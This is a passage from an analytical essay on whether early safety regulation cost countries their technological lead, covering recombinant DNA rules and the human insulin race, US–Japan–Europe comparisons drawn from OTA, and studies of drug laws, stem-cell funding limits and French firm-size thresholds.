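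In the DNA Learning Center interview *Government restrictions on working with recombinant DNA, Walter Gilbert*, Gilbert recalls a month of unsuccessful work at Porton Down, in a laboratory designed so that staff could sterilise the whole place if an alarm went off. The Harvard Crimson's *Sorry, It Sort of Leaked* (1978) attributes the failure to a contaminated tube. Harvard responded by telling its researchers to clean their glassware in acid. The mistake could have happened anywhere, but the team had only one chance at Porton Down, whereas in Massachusetts it could have thrown away the tube and tried again.

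The Crimson attributes the trip to less stringent British regulations. That can be only part of the explanation, because a P4 laboratory met the highest American standard of physical containment. The shortage of P4 laboratories in the United States probably mattered at least as much.

The rules for human DNA were strict because DNA taken from a human cell might carry an unknown virus. Boyer avoided them by using a synthetic gene, which chemists could build from scratch to contain only the sequence they had chosen. In February 1977 he arranged for Keiichi Itakura and Arthur Riggs, two specialists at the City of Hope hospital near Los Angeles, to make an artificial insulin gene.

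They tested the method on a smaller hormone, somatostatin, and announced their success in December 1977. Insulin has two chains, so the team made a gene for each, grew the chains in separate bacteria and joined them. The team succeeded in August 1978. The drug maker Eli Lilly then signed a contract with Genentech, which announced the result on 6 September. In 1982 the two companies' human insulin became the first recombinant medicine to win American approval.

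### Did the rules decide who won?

Yi thinks the outcome of the race to make human insulin "might have been different" without Asilomar. There is good evidence that the rules changed Genentech's method. Riggs recalled that the controversy over recombinant DNA influenced the change, and Boyer had seen breaches of the rules disrupt other projects. Invention & Technology's *The New Insulin* reports that legal restrictions hampered Harvard more than Genentech because Harvard was using natural genes. Gilbert's Harvard group might have finished before Genentech if it had been able to work on human insulin at MIT while it was succeeding with rat insulin.

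But Genentech might have won anyway. *Sources of Medical Technology* (1995), a National Academies volume, attributes the company's success to its different goals and strategy. Genentech needed a product to sell, while university scientists also wanted to learn how genes work. A company with that aim might have chosen synthetic DNA under any rules, since it could design the gene for the purpose.

The rules therefore changed how the race was won and may have changed who won it. All three main competitors were American, however, so even if the rules kept Harvard from winning, the winner was a company in California and the country lost nothing to a foreign rival. The rules may even have helped the American industry by encouraging a method that proved valuable, since Yi describes the patents from Riggs and Itakura's work as fundamental to biotechnology. Nobody planned that benefit, though, and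 a restriction that forces scientists to change methods will not usually lead them to a better one.

### How much time did researchers lose?

Some of the delays have dates:

| Restriction | How long it lasted | What it held up |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pause | 7 months, from July 1974 to February 1975 | Two kinds of experiment |
| Cambridge moratorium | About 7 months, from 1976 to 1977 | Research at Harvard and MIT |
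| Certification of pBR322 | About 7 months from Boyer's request | Cloning with that vector |
| Hold on Charles Thomas's grants | 5 months | Recombinant work in one Harvard laboratory |
| First NIH guidelines | 30 months, from June 1976 to January 1979 | Mainly research on animal, human and viral genes |

These periods overlap and affected different people, so adding them up would exaggerate the loss. Most research could also continue under the guidelines in a suitable laboratory.

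Thomas's case shows how missing paperwork could stop research that broke no safety rule. He had sat on the committee that developed the guidelines, although he considered the dangers imaginary. An environmental group discovered that NIH had no formal agreement on file for his experiments, and NIH held up his recombinant DNA grants while it investigated. Investigators found no unsafe practice, but they did find a muddle for which NIH, Harvard and Thomas shared responsibility.

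LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who served three terms on the national committee, made the best-known estimate of the total delay. In the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir of the controversy, he wrote that Asilomar and the committee probably delayed research by "2 or 3 years at the most". He did not explain how he reached this estimate, and because he had helped run the system, he had reason to defend it.

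His upper limit of three years looks high for the field as a whole. Four and a half years passed between the call for a pause and the first relaxation of the guidelines. To lose three years in that time, researchers would have had to advance at a third of their normal speed. Yet during those years they cloned the rat insulin gene, made two human hormones in bacteria and developed vectors that laboratories used for decades. Some research on viruses and human genes may well have been delayed that long, but work on ordinary bacterial genes was probably delayed much less.

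Even a careful count would miss the scientists who never proposed an experiment because they did not expect to find a laboratory for it. Complaints are some evidence that the rules discouraged research in this way. Many researchers resented waiting for NIH's permission, and by early 1979 even Maxine Singer, who had helped to organise Asilomar, worried that the committee was becoming "ponderous". There is less evidence for the complaint that work moved abroad. In the clearest example, the Harvard team spent a month at Porton Down and then came home.

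### Did the rules also protect research?

Fredrickson believed that scientists would have had less freedom without the guidelines. By 1976 scientists were losing patience with the Asilomar agreement, and critics in several towns were threatening to restrict or ban the work if the federal government did not act. In 1977 the environmental group Friends of the Earth asked a court to stop all recombinant DNA research. When NIH defended its risk study in a separate lawsuit, the judge accepted that the agency had seriously examined the possible consequences. In such disputes, scientists could cite clear rules and a public record of the reasons for them.

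Walters adds that scientists won public trust by raising the dangers themselves before anyone was harmed. But their warning also helped cause the alarm, which weakens this argument. Fredrickson admits that the decision to be cautious "gave rise to dangerous overreaction". The guidelines did not calm the public at once, and Cambridge imposed its moratorium after they came out. People became less worried as the experiments continued without accidents and the medical benefits became clearer.

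The argument that the rules gave companies a stable setting is more convincing for manufacturing than for early research. Investors funded Genentech before NIH issued its guidelines. Lilly began work on human insulin when no federal guidelines for large-scale production existed, as its research chief, Irving Johnson, later wrote in Science. When Lilly needed to grow engineered bacteria in large tanks, it could submit its plans to a committee that already understood the subject. Fredrickson thought this review helped prevent delays between the laboratory and the factory. He was hardly a neutral judge, but the first product reached the market only four years after Genentech's announcement.

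By then the United States led the new industry, as a congressional study confirmed in 1984. On the first two of the four questions, the country was ahead and the rules were binding, since they kept university scientists from doing experiments they wanted to do. American researchers lost months on particular projects, and perhaps a year or two in the most restricted areas, but the country kept its lead.

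The United States might have been further ahead without the guidelines, but it could withstand a delay better than most countries. It had more molecular biologists than any other country, generous public funding and investors willing to back a company with no product. Its main rivals also had rules for recombinant DNA and relaxed them at roughly the same time, so the delay put American scientists at less of a disadvantage than it would have if only the United States had imposed rules.

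## Did stricter recombinant DNA rules hold back Japan and Europe?

By 1983 Japan, West Germany, France, Britain and Switzerland all had stricter rules for recombinant DNA than the United States, and all five were behind it in the new biotechnology industry. The stricter rules could explain why, but so could other differences between the countries.

The study that confirmed this lead also examined the rules. Two congressional committees had asked the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which then advised Congress on science, to compare the United States with these five rivals. In the chapter *Health, Safety, and Environmental Regulation* (1984), OTA judged each country on how restrictive its rules were and how uncertain they left companies about what they had to do. Companies in the United States faced uncertainty too. Two federal agencies both claimed authority over a drug for cattle,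 and its manufacturer spent extra money trying to satisfy them both.

OTA admitted that foreign rules were hard to find and interpret, and that officials abroad had more discretion than American officials in enforcing them. A country with strict written rules could therefore have enforced them leniently. OTA also left out the benefits of regulation because it lacked data on the harm each country's rules had prevented. Its ranking shows where companies faced the most obstacles, which is the right measure for comparing competitiveness but a poor way to judge which country's rules were best.

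| Country | Laboratory guidelines | Work in large volumes | Time to approve a new drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Least restrictive | Review by the institution's own committee | Just under 3 years on average in 1980 |
| Switzerland | Next least restrictive | No special approval | 6 to 10 months |
| France | About equal to Britain | Outside the guidelines, but probably case by case | 6 to 8 months |
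| Britain | About equal to France | Case by case | No figure, but OTA thought it the fastest |
| West Germany | Slightly stricter than France and Britain | Not mentioned in the guidelines | 4 to 6 months |
| Japan | Most restrictive | Government permission above 20 litres | Officially 1 to 3 years, longer in practice |

The differences within Europe were small. West Germany ranked below France and Britain mainly because its scientists needed government approval before starting even moderately risky experiments. American rules were not always the lightest. Britain required less containment than the United States for work on insulin and interferon (a protein with potential as a drug), which were two of the products companies wanted most.

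### Japan's 20-litre limit

Anyone in Japan who wanted to grow more than 20 litres of engineered cells needed the government's permission. OTA reported that companies found this permission extremely hard to get, and that only six had obtained it.

A biologist can clone a gene in a flask, but a company needs large tanks to make enough of a drug for trials and later for sale. It must also learn how the cells behave in a tank, where it is harder to keep the temperature and oxygen even. A firm limited to 20 litres therefore cannot prepare for production, although it can still do research.

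The limit affected fermentation, an area where Japan was especially strong. Japanese companies had long used microbes to make amino acids and antibiotics, and the country had more fermentation plants and more engineers trained to run them than the United States. The guidelines also allowed few combinations of host organism and vector, and OTA thought this restriction might stop some commercially promising research altogether.

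The United States once had a lower limit. According to Teichmann's *Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research* (1983), the American guidelines of November 1980 prohibited experiments with more than ten litres. However, firms such as Lilly could ask the national committee to review their plans, and by 1983 a company needed approval only from its own institutional committee.

OTA expected Japan's prime minister to relax the limit in August 1983, so that ordinary laboratory rules would cover the less hazardous work. But in 1986 Geoffrey Karny, a consultant to the United Nations Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO), found that "certain large-scale work" in Japan still needed government approval. His paper, later published as UNIDO's *An International Approach to Biotechnology Safety*, described the Japanese guidelines as historically among the most restrictive in the world. Both countries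 had restricted large volumes, but Japan did so for longer.

Even so, OTA expected Japan to become America's main competitor, ahead of European countries with looser rules. Japan had its fermentation industry and a government that had made biotechnology a national priority. Switzerland had the loosest guidelines after the United States and good basic science, but almost no new biotechnology firms. If laboratory rules had decided the order, Switzerland should have come second and Japan last. OTA's ranking was partly a forecast, however, and Japan might have caught up faster without the limit.

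### The drug laws mattered more

OTA concluded that existing laws would affect the industry more than the special rules for recombinant DNA, and that drug approval would matter most. The United States was worse placed on drug approval than every rival except Japan. After human trials that often took five or six years, an American company waited almost three years on average for a decision, compared with about five months for a German company.

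American law also banned the export of most drugs that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not approved. Large American companies had built factories abroad partly for this reason, but new biotechnology firms could rarely afford to. Some had contracts that required them to give a foreign partner the organism that made a drug if they could not supply the drug in bulk. Genentech argued that the ban would force it to transfer its technology in this way. OTA thought firms could avoid the problem by writing their contracts differently. The ban is still good evidence of a rule pushing production and expertise out of a country, but the country was the United States and the rule was not specific to recombinant DNA.

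Genetic Literacy Project's *Happy 43rd birthday, GMO insulin* (2025), an article on a website that promotes biotechnology, reports that the FDA approved human insulin, the industry's first drug, in five months in 1982, when the average approval took 31.5 months. British regulators approved it in the same year, so Britain's faster system gave the country no great advantage with this product, although it could have given one with later products.

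The United States led the industry despite having the second-slowest drug approval of the six countries, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the lead goes to the country with the lightest regulation. Foreign companies also needed the FDA's approval to sell in the large American market, but its delays probably hurt American firms more. American firms usually sold at home first, while European firms could start earning money in Europe as they waited.

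### Copying the American rules

Most of the stricter foreign rules originally came from the United States. UNIDO counted about 27 countries with recombinant DNA guidelines, most of which were modeled on the American or British ones.

Cassata and de Chadarevian (2025) report in *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* that some European scientists were suspicious of the pause Berg's committee proposed in 1974. Charles Weissmann, a molecular biologist in Zurich, recalled that a colleague feared the Americans were creating "a closed shop", in which they would continue exploring their early results while a moratorium stopped everyone else from learning the technique.

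Weissmann belonged to the European Molecular Biology Organization (EMBO), an association of leading biologists. In February 1976, four months before NIH issued its guidelines, an EMBO committee proposed that most of Western Europe adopt them. EMBO wanted the same rules on both sides of the Atlantic so that European scientists would not be at a disadvantage. The committee regarded the American guidelines as "the upper limit of stringency necessary" and planned experiments to test whether the risks were real. In one, researchers would put DNA from a mouse virus into bacteria and give the bacteria to mice.

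Countries that copied the American rules had to keep updating their own to stay in step, because NIH repeatedly relaxed its guidelines from 1979 on. By 1985 nearly 90% of American recombinant DNA experiments were exempt, according to the National Academies' *Governmental Regulation of Biotechnology*. Switzerland's guidelines were stricter largely because they followed an earlier American version. The new European Molecular Biology Laboratory in Heidelberg built a high-containment facility for risky experiments, but relaxed guidelines soon made it obsolete.

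The United States was the first country to write detailed rules and one of the first to relax them. This suggests that a country's position in 1983 depended less on whether it had regulated than on whether it had kept its rules up to date. NIH could change its guidelines without Congress, which helped the United States do so.

The comparison cannot show that having rules was harmless, because all six countries had them. The strength of American industry may also have been partly a cause of the quick revision of the rules, not only a result of it. The United States had more scientists and biotechnology companies than its rivals, so more people there had reason to press for looser rules. Teichmann reports that drug manufacturers, and scientists afraid of losing the American lead, lobbied hard against the bills in Congress.

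### Germany's law and the Hoechst plant

West Germany adopted voluntary guidelines in 1978 and replaced them with a binding law in June 1990, when other countries had been relaxing their rules for a decade. The best-known dispute of those years was over a plan by Hoechst, a chemical and drug company, to make human insulin in Frankfurt.

Hoechst planned to grow engineered bacteria in one part of the plant, extract proinsulin from them in another and turn it into insulin in a third. The Scientist's *Biotech Plant Draws Fire in Germany* reports that the authorities approved the second stage of the $40 million project, then reversed their decision after several hundred citizens objected. The officials had little expertise in the subject. According to a paper from the Bundestag, the German parliament, they referred biological safety questions to a federal advisory commission, although no law defined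 the commission's role in licensing.

In November 1989 a court in the state of Hesse ordered Hoechst to stop building a gene technology plant. According to the Los Angeles Times' *W. German Gene Plant Blocked*, the court held that nobody could build or run such a plant until parliament specifically authorised the use of gene technology. At this point, therefore, the lack of a law was delaying Hoechst, and the 1990 Act provided the legal basis it needed.

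Approval under the Act could still take years. The authorities approved a $66.8 million insulin plant in June 1994 after reviewing the application for more than two years, according to The Pharma Letter's *Hoechst Go-Ahead for Gentech Plant* (1994). By then Lilly's insulin had been on the American market for more than eleven years. Scientists also found the Act a burden, and Germany revised it in 1993. Changes proposed in another Bundestag paper suggest what they objected to. One would have let a laboratory register similar experiments as a group, and another would have let scientists exchange engineered organisms with colleagues abroad without a permit.

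The authorities and courts caused only part of Hoechst's delay. OTA had already found in 1984 that large European drug and chemical companies were hesitant to invest in biotechnology. But Hoechst clearly lost something by waiting years for permission after it had decided to invest. It was also one of Germany's largest companies, so it seems unlikely that legislators restricted the industry because it was too weak to resist.

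Insulin production did not leave Frankfurt for good. According to Pharmaceutical Technology, Hoechst's drug business and the American company Pfizer built another insulin plant there in 1998 and 1999, creating 200 jobs.

### Did companies take their research abroad?

The Los Angeles Times reported in 1989 that public opposition and slow licensing had discouraged "most firms" from genetic research and production in West Germany. It gave no figures and named no company other than Hoechst. The report is evidence that the problem was widely recognised, but it doesn't show how much research West Germany lost, or whether companies moved it abroad or never started it.

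Hoechst made a research agreement with Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston in 1981, eight years before the court decision and nine before the Act. Other foreign companies were paying for research at American universities to get what OTA called a "window on the technology". They wanted access to the leading scientists, and would have had reason to go to the United States whatever the rules were at home. Strict rules may have made later moves more attractive, but they did not start the shift of research to the United States.

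In Britain, a House of Commons committee also worried in 1979 that strict controls would drive researchers overseas. Teichmann thinks interferon is a perfect example of the danger, because British scientists discovered it but companies in the United States and Switzerland were preparing to produce it. But laboratory rules are a doubtful explanation, because by 1983 Britain's containment rules for interferon were lighter than America's. The more obvious difference was that the United States had many companies trying to turn such discoveries into products.

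### Why else did the United States lead?

OTA expected regulation to have a "moderately important" effect on the industry. It considered three other factors more important: money for companies, public funding of research, and a supply of trained scientists.

In 1983 the American government spent about $511 million on basic research in biotechnology. It spent more on basic biology than any rival government, even relative to the country's size. This helps explain why Americans invented the recombinant DNA technique and why so many people knew how to use it. It is a weaker explanation for why the United States also led in business, because Britain, West Germany and Switzerland had strong basic science too, and the American government spent only $6.4 million on the general engineering problems companies face in moving from the laboratory to the factory.

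Venture capital, money that investors put into risky young companies, explains more of America's commercial lead. It had helped start more than 100 American biotechnology firms since 1976, and 23 of them raised about $450 million in five months of 1983. Tax laws in Europe and Japan did less to encourage such investment, and established companies did nearly all the commercial work there. The Swiss example suggests that light rules were not enough to attract investors, though strict ones might have deterred them.

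The patent system also favoured Americans. An American scientist who published a discovery still had a year to apply for a patent, while in the four European countries publishing first usually ruled one out. But patents cannot have started the American lead. The Supreme Court's decision on engineered organisms, the law that made it easier for universities to patent their research, and the grant of Cohen and Boyer's patent all came in 1980, when Genentech was already four years old. Genentech may, however, have been counting on patents from the beginning.

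Scientists were moving from Europe to the United States long before anyone regulated recombinant DNA. Cassata and de Chadarevian explain that European biologists founded EMBO in 1964 partly to stop this brain drain. Ullrich, who cloned the rat insulin gene, was one of the scientists who left Europe. American scientists could also move easily between universities and companies, as Boyer did.

These advantages reinforced one another. Public money trained scientists, some of whom started companies, and investors financed the companies because they expected patents and profits. With only six countries to compare, nobody can say exactly how much each advantage contributed. But the research funding and the brain drain came before the rules, so differences between the American and foreign guidelines cannot have caused them.

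### The four questions for the three regions

The United States kept its lead through the early guidelines and slow drug approval, although American companies continued to fear losing it. At a symposium in 1985, Richard Mahoney of Monsanto warned that if regulation delayed new products, "we will lose our lead" and American farmers might end up buying engineered seeds from Japan or Europe. The National Academies also quote William Ruckelshaus, a former head of the Environmental Protection Agency, who thought that too little regulation could ruin the industry's prospects as surely as too much, because companies depend on the public's trust. Neither prediction was properly tested, since American regulation was neither very heavy nor absent.

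European scientists were already trying to catch up with the Americans in recombinant DNA before either side had rules. Germany's later restrictions were binding and probably made it harder to catch up, but they came too late to explain a gap that OTA had measured in 1984.

The case for a larger loss is strongest for Japan. It was behind in genetics but ahead in fermentation, so it might have been on course to lead in manufacturing, and the government restricted the work that would have used this strength. Comparing Japanese and American output of engineered drugs before and after Japan relaxed its limit could test this. OTA could not make that comparison because only a handful of products had reached the market anywhere by the end of 1983.

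## What do other cases and statistical studies show about safety rules and innovation?

The three famous cases were selected for their outcomes, so they cannot show how often early safety rules caused a country to lose its lead. Estimating that rate would require counting the lesser-known cases too.

Suppose a historian lists 100 technologies and finds that the leading country regulated 20 of them strictly from the start and lost its lead in five of those. If leading countries also lost their lead in 20 of the other 80, they lost it a quarter of the time with or without strict rules. The five cases that an opponent of regulation could cite would be no evidence that the rules mattered.

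Nobody appears to have compiled such a list. A simpler check is to sort known cases by their rules and results and see whether every combination occurs.

| | Kept or gained a lead | Lost a lead or fell behind |
|---|---|---|
| Strict rules early on | United States: recombinant DNA, airliners | Britain: petrol cars, compared with France. Europe: GM crops. United States: building nuclear reactors |
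| Few strict rules early on | France: petrol cars around 1900. United States: GM crops | United States: semiconductors, to Japan. Britain: medicines, 1890–1940 |

The popular argument that early safety rules make countries lose technological leadership relies on British cars and European crops, where less regulated rivals pulled ahead. It leaves out countries that regulated early and still led, as well as countries that fell behind without strict rules.

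The US government began certifying aircraft under a 1926 law, when the industry was small, and American companies later dominated the world airliner market for decades. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for regulating AI in a similar way, explains that a manufacturer now cannot sell a new type of aircraft until the Federal Aviation Administration has approved it on the basis of safety tests. The European company Airbus has delivered more airliners than Boeing every year since 2019, but its aircraft have to pass comparable tests, so strict certification does not explain Boeing's decline.

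American companies created the semiconductor industry but lost the lead to Japan in the late 1970s, according to *Going, Going, Gone?* (2021) from ITIF, a Washington think tank that favours industrial policy. ITIF blames inattentive government. Its *Not Again* (2024) makes the same complaint about several other advanced industries that the United States led in the 1960s, and says policymakers were too laissez-faire. ITIF means they gave too little support, not that they imposed too few safety rules. Still, a country can lose an industry without having regulated it strictly.

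In *Modernising the business of health*, Liebenau (2013) compared British drug makers with their German and American rivals between 1890 and 1940 and concluded that British patent and drug laws created "neither pressures nor rewards for growth".

The table has examples of all four combinations, but it doesn't show how common each one is. Medicines offer the best evidence on the size of the effect, because governments have regulated them strictly for decades and economists have measured the results.

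### Fewer new drugs after 1962

From 1938, American companies had to show the FDA that a new drug was safe. Congress made the rules much stricter in 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused birth defects in Europe while the FDA was still reviewing it. *Regulation of the Pharmaceutical-Biotechnology Industry* (Danzon and Keuffel, 2014) describes the changes. Companies now had to prove that a drug worked, usually by giving it to some patients and a placebo to others. The FDA no longer had a deadline for rejecting an application, and it gained control over clinical trials and manufacturing.

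The drug industry was already large when this rule came in, so it was not an early rule, but it was certainly binding. The economist Sam Peltzman published the best-known estimate of its effect in 1973. He used figures from 1948 to 1962 to work out how the number of new drugs depended on the size of the market, and then predicted the number that companies would have introduced without the new law. His prediction stayed close to the earlier average of about 40 a year, but the actual number fell to about 16. Peltzman attributed the whole difference to the law and found little sign that it had kept many ineffective drugs off the market.

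One problem with this estimate is that new drug introductions had peaked in about 1959 and were already falling when Congress acted. Companies may have been running out of easy discoveries, or thalidomide may have made them and their customers more careful, and a forecast based on market size would not account for either.

Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and L. G. Thomas tried to allow for such causes in 1978 by comparing the United States with Britain, which did not yet require proof that drugs worked. They measured how many new drugs companies discovered for each dollar of research. Between the start and the end of the 1960s, that number fell roughly sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. If it would have fallen threefold in the United States without the American law, the law roughly doubled the research cost of a new drug, which is a large effect but much less than the whole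 decline. However, Britain also tightened its safety checks in the 1960s, so regulation may have caused some of the British decline too.

Danzon and Keuffel cite estimates that the cost of bringing a drug to market kept rising, from $138 million in the 1970s to $1.3 billion by 2005, including the cost of failed drugs and of capital tied up for years. They attribute only part of the increase to regulation.

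A count of new drugs also gives equal weight to a cure and a useless pill. Congress wanted fewer useless pills, so some of the decline was intended. But the law also discouraged drugs that patients needed. Trials cost much the same however many people have a disease, so companies had less reason to work on rare ones. In 1983 Congress gave makers of drugs for rare diseases a tax credit for half the cost of trials and seven years without a similar competitor, but it did not lower the standard of proof. By 1998 there were more than five times as many drugs for rare diseases as in 1979, while the number of other drugs had less than doubled. Danzon and Keuffel warn that the increase includes some drugs with large markets that companies had registered for a rare use.

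### Invented in America, sold first in Europe

American patients often waited longer for new drugs than Europeans did. The pharmacologist William Wardell documented this "drug lag" in the 1970s. In *Regulation and Drug Development*, he and Lasagna compared the introduction of new drugs in Britain and the United States and considered how the delay affected treatment.

Louis Lasagna later found a similar pattern in biotechnology. His figures appear in a chapter of *The Role of Government in the Development of Biotechnology* (Rudolph, 1996). By the end of 1992, companies had brought 14 new biotechnology medicines to market somewhere in the world. All 14 were on sale in at least one European country, 11 in the United States and 10 in Japan. Most had originated in the United States and begun their trials there, yet they tended to reach the market first in Europe. The FDA took longer on average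 than European regulators to review them, but Lasagna thought the difference in trial length mattered more. Trials took just over three years in the United States and two in Europe.

The comparison slightly favors Europe, because a drug sold only in Italy counts as European even if Germans could not buy it. Still, strict rules delayed the use of these medicines in the United States without driving their invention abroad.

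American drug companies dominated the world market in the 1950s, but their share of sales and new products fell over the next two decades. The 1962 law may have contributed. But American shares also fell in many other industries as Europe and Japan recovered from the Second World War, so the law isn't needed to explain the decline in medicines. In the late 1990s, Cockburn, Henderson and colleagues wrote in *Pharmaceuticals and Biotechnology* that American drug companies had an "indisputable lead".

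Cockburn and colleagues think the 1962 law helped to build that lead, together with strong patents and public money for research. A company that has to prove its drugs work needs good scientists, and companies with good scientists were better prepared when molecular biology changed the industry. Of 21 important drugs introduced between 1965 and 1992, companies had developed only five with essentially no help from public research. Cockburn and colleagues accept that nobody can say precisely how much each policy contributed.

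Drug prices are another confounder. Lasagna points out that every other developed country had a formal system for controlling drug costs, and the American market brings in almost half of the industry's worldwide revenue. The prospect of high American prices may have kept companies investing despite the rules. A technology without such a profitable market might have suffered more.

### Strict Britain and lenient France

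L. G. Thomas took the argument for strict rules furthest in *Implicit Industrial Policy* (1994), which compared the success of British drug companies with the failure of French ones. After thalidomide, Britain introduced a demanding safety review. Weak companies left the market, the industry launched fewer minor drugs meant only for British patients, and the strongest firms turned to ambitious products that they could sell worldwide. French regulators were more lenient, so French companies could survive on minor products for the home market. On this view, strict safety review raises the standard of the companies that pass it.

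Drug withdrawals provide a rough check on how strict each country was. The campaign group Public Citizen counted 56 drugs first marketed in 1970 or later that at least one of four countries had withdrawn for safety reasons by the end of 1992. According to BioWorld, France had withdrawn 31 of them, Germany 30, Britain 23 and the United States nine. This fits Thomas's description of Britain and France. The figures also suggest that the American delays kept some unsafe drugs off the market. But a country that approves fewer drugs has fewer to withdraw, so the figures exaggerate how well American regulators told good drugs from bad. Germany also had a strong drug industry despite withdrawing nearly as many drugs as France.

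Britain and France also paid for drugs differently, which weakens Thomas's argument. British prices were higher on average and rewarded important new drugs, while French prices were low and favoured local companies making imitations. Those policies could have produced the same result even if the two countries had identical safety rules. Thomas's evidence is a history of two industries, which makes it hard to separate the effects of pricing from those of safety rules.

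*The Impact Of Regulatory Stringency On The Foreign Direct Investment Of Global Pharmaceutical Firms*, a wider study of 20 drug companies and 19 national markets, found no relation between how strictly a country regulated and how much these companies invested there, after allowing for other features of the market. It also found that companies invested more where price controls were tighter. Price controls probably don't attract drug companies, so the study may have missed something else that these countries had in common. A missed factor could also have affected its finding on regulation.

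### American stem-cell research after 2001

Studies of drug laws have to compare whole countries or decades. Jeffrey Furman, Fiona Murray and Scott Stern could make a better comparison, because one American decision affected one narrow field of research but not a similar one.

In 1998 James Thomson's laboratory at the University of Wisconsin isolated human embryonic stem cells, which can develop into any type of cell in the body. Obtaining them meant destroying human embryos. In August 2001 President George W. Bush announced that scientists could use federal money to study lines of these cells that already existed, but not to create or study new ones. Many of the existing lines were of little medical use because mouse cells had contaminated them. Scientists could still use private or state money for new lines, but those who also had federal grants had to run a separate laboratory.

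The motive for the policy was ethical rather than safety-related, but it worked as a condition on federal money, as the recombinant DNA guidelines of 1976 did.

Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, used research on RNA interference, a way of switching off genes, to estimate how American stem cell research would have grown without the limits. Both fields emerged in 1998 from pioneering work by American scientists and spread abroad at a similar rate. Few laboratories could switch between them, so the limits were unlikely to affect research on RNA interference.

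They started with 16 founding papers on human embryonic stem cells, taken from a June 2001 government report, and about 50 on RNA interference. For each year up to 2007, they counted later papers that cited these, separating American papers from foreign ones. They then measured how far American stem-cell research fell behind foreign stem-cell research, after allowing for any similar change in RNA interference.

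The estimates are shortfalls, not necessarily absolute declines. As a simplified example, suppose foreign papers on stem cells doubled while American ones stayed level, and both American and foreign papers on RNA interference doubled. The method would give a 50% fall in American stem-cell research, although Americans published as much as before.

The shortfall was 51% in 2001 and 59% in 2002–03, then fell to 29% in 2004–07. By 2007, Furman and colleagues detected no remaining difference between the United States and other countries.

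Papers take at least six months to appear, so a decision in August can explain little of the shortfall in 2001. Furman and colleagues attribute the shortfall to uncertainty after the 2000 election. The outgoing government had invited grant applications, and the new one put them on hold. Uncertainty about the rules may therefore have hurt scientists as much as the rules did.

The average shortfall was about 33% at the 25 leading American universities, where research recovered almost completely after 2003, and 46% at other institutions, where the recovery was only partial. Rich universities could raise their own money. Harvard, for example, opened a stem-cell institute in 2004 and had about $50 million from donors by 2006. American scientists also worked with colleagues abroad, and papers with both American and foreign authors fell behind in 2001 but not afterwards.

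In *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States* (2015), Vakili, McGahan and colleagues found 1,847 papers on human embryonic stem cells from 1999 to 2010. They concluded that the policy had no significant effect on the total amount of American research. The two studies can both be right, because scientists published only 42 papers in the first five years after Thomson's discovery, and even a severe shortfall in those years would hardly change the total for the whole period.

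Vakili and colleagues also compared each country's share of these papers with its share in two related fields:

| Country | Rules on human embryonic stem cells | Share of papers on them | Share of other stem-cell papers | Share of papers on RNA interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Limits on federal money | 34% | 29% | 34% |
| Germany | Tight | 4% | 8% | 7% |
| Japan | Tight | 4% | 9% | 10% |
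| France | Tight | 2% | 4% | 4% |
| Israel | Flexible | 4% | 1% | 1% |
| Singapore | Flexible | 4% | 1% | 1% |

The United States kept its lead, with Britain a distant second at 8%. Germany, Japan and France had at most about half the share that their strength in related fields would suggest. Germany, for example, let scientists study existing cell lines but banned them from making new ones, whoever paid. This is good evidence that strict rules can hold a country back in a field of research, although public hostility could explain both the rules and the lack of research. Classifying Japan as strict is also disputable, because Furman and colleagues place it among the more permissive countries.

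Countries with more flexible rules gained from others' caution. Researchers in China, India and Brazil told an interviewer that American reluctance had given them an opportunity. American states replaced some of the missing federal money, providing $250 million in 2007. The policy reduced American work on creating new cell lines, which it targeted, but that work made up less than a tenth of the field.

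### French companies with 49 employees

A French company that reaches 50 employees takes on many new duties. It has to set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of its payroll, create a health and safety committee and appoint a union representative. Many companies stop growing just short of the threshold.

*The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, 2023) uses this threshold to study how regulation affects patenting. A company with 49 employees has less reason to invent a better product if success would force it to hire and cross the threshold. The researchers found fewer innovative companies just below 50 employees than the general pattern would predict. That could reflect other differences between companies, so they also studied how companies responded when demand grew in their export markets. Most patented more, but those just below the threshold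 responded much less. An earlier version of the study covered more than 150,000 companies between 1994 and 2007, according to ITIF (2021).

They then used an economic model to estimate that the rules reduced innovation across the whole country by about 5.7%, as much as a 2.6% tax on profits would. That would lower annual economic growth from 1.7% to 1.6%, a difference that adds up over decades. These estimates depend on the model's assumptions, whereas the reluctance of companies just below the threshold shows up directly in the data.

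The rules reduced minor improvements but had no measurable effect on major inventions, which Aghion and colleagues identified by how often later patents cited them and how new the wording of their patents was. A company that expects to pay for crossing the threshold wants to grow well past it, so it has no reason to give up on a big idea. The rules also pushed companies towards labour-saving inventions.

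Other researchers have found different effects. Griffith and Macartney, comparing subsidiaries of multinationals in several countries, found that laws restricting dismissal discouraged major inventions but not minor ones. Acharya and colleagues found that such laws could encourage innovation, perhaps because employers could no longer exploit inventive staff by threatening to dismiss them. All of these studies concern labour rules. They show that regulation can change how much companies invent, but a safety rule for a particular product may have a larger or smaller effect than a general burden on employers.

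### Can strict rules help?

In the 1990s the business economist Michael Porter argued that strict environmental rules could make companies more competitive. Pollution is often a sign of waste, and a company forced to reduce it may find a cheaper way to work. If other countries later adopt similar rules, the first companies to comply can sell them the solution. Porter thought this would happen only with well-designed rules, which set a goal and let companies choose how to reach it.

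Critics asked why companies needed a law to make them save money. Porter and his co-author Claas van der Linde replied that managers have limited time and information, so they overlook opportunities. That is surely true of some managers, but it doesn't establish whether the savings usually exceed the cost of the rules.

Adam Jaffe and Karen Palmer found in 1997 that when an American manufacturing industry's spending on pollution control rose, its research spending tended to rise later. They found little evidence that the industry obtained more patents. Companies may have spent the extra research money on meeting the rules rather than on new products, or made improvements that they did not patent.

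The European Union's carbon market, which began in 2005, allows a more precise test because it covers only some companies. Raphael Calel and Antoine Dechezleprêtre compared regulated companies with similar unregulated ones and reported in 2016 that the market had increased the regulated companies' low-carbon patenting by up to 10%. They found no reduction in other patents. But the regulated companies do only a small part of Europe's low-carbon research, so the increase across Europe was about 1%.

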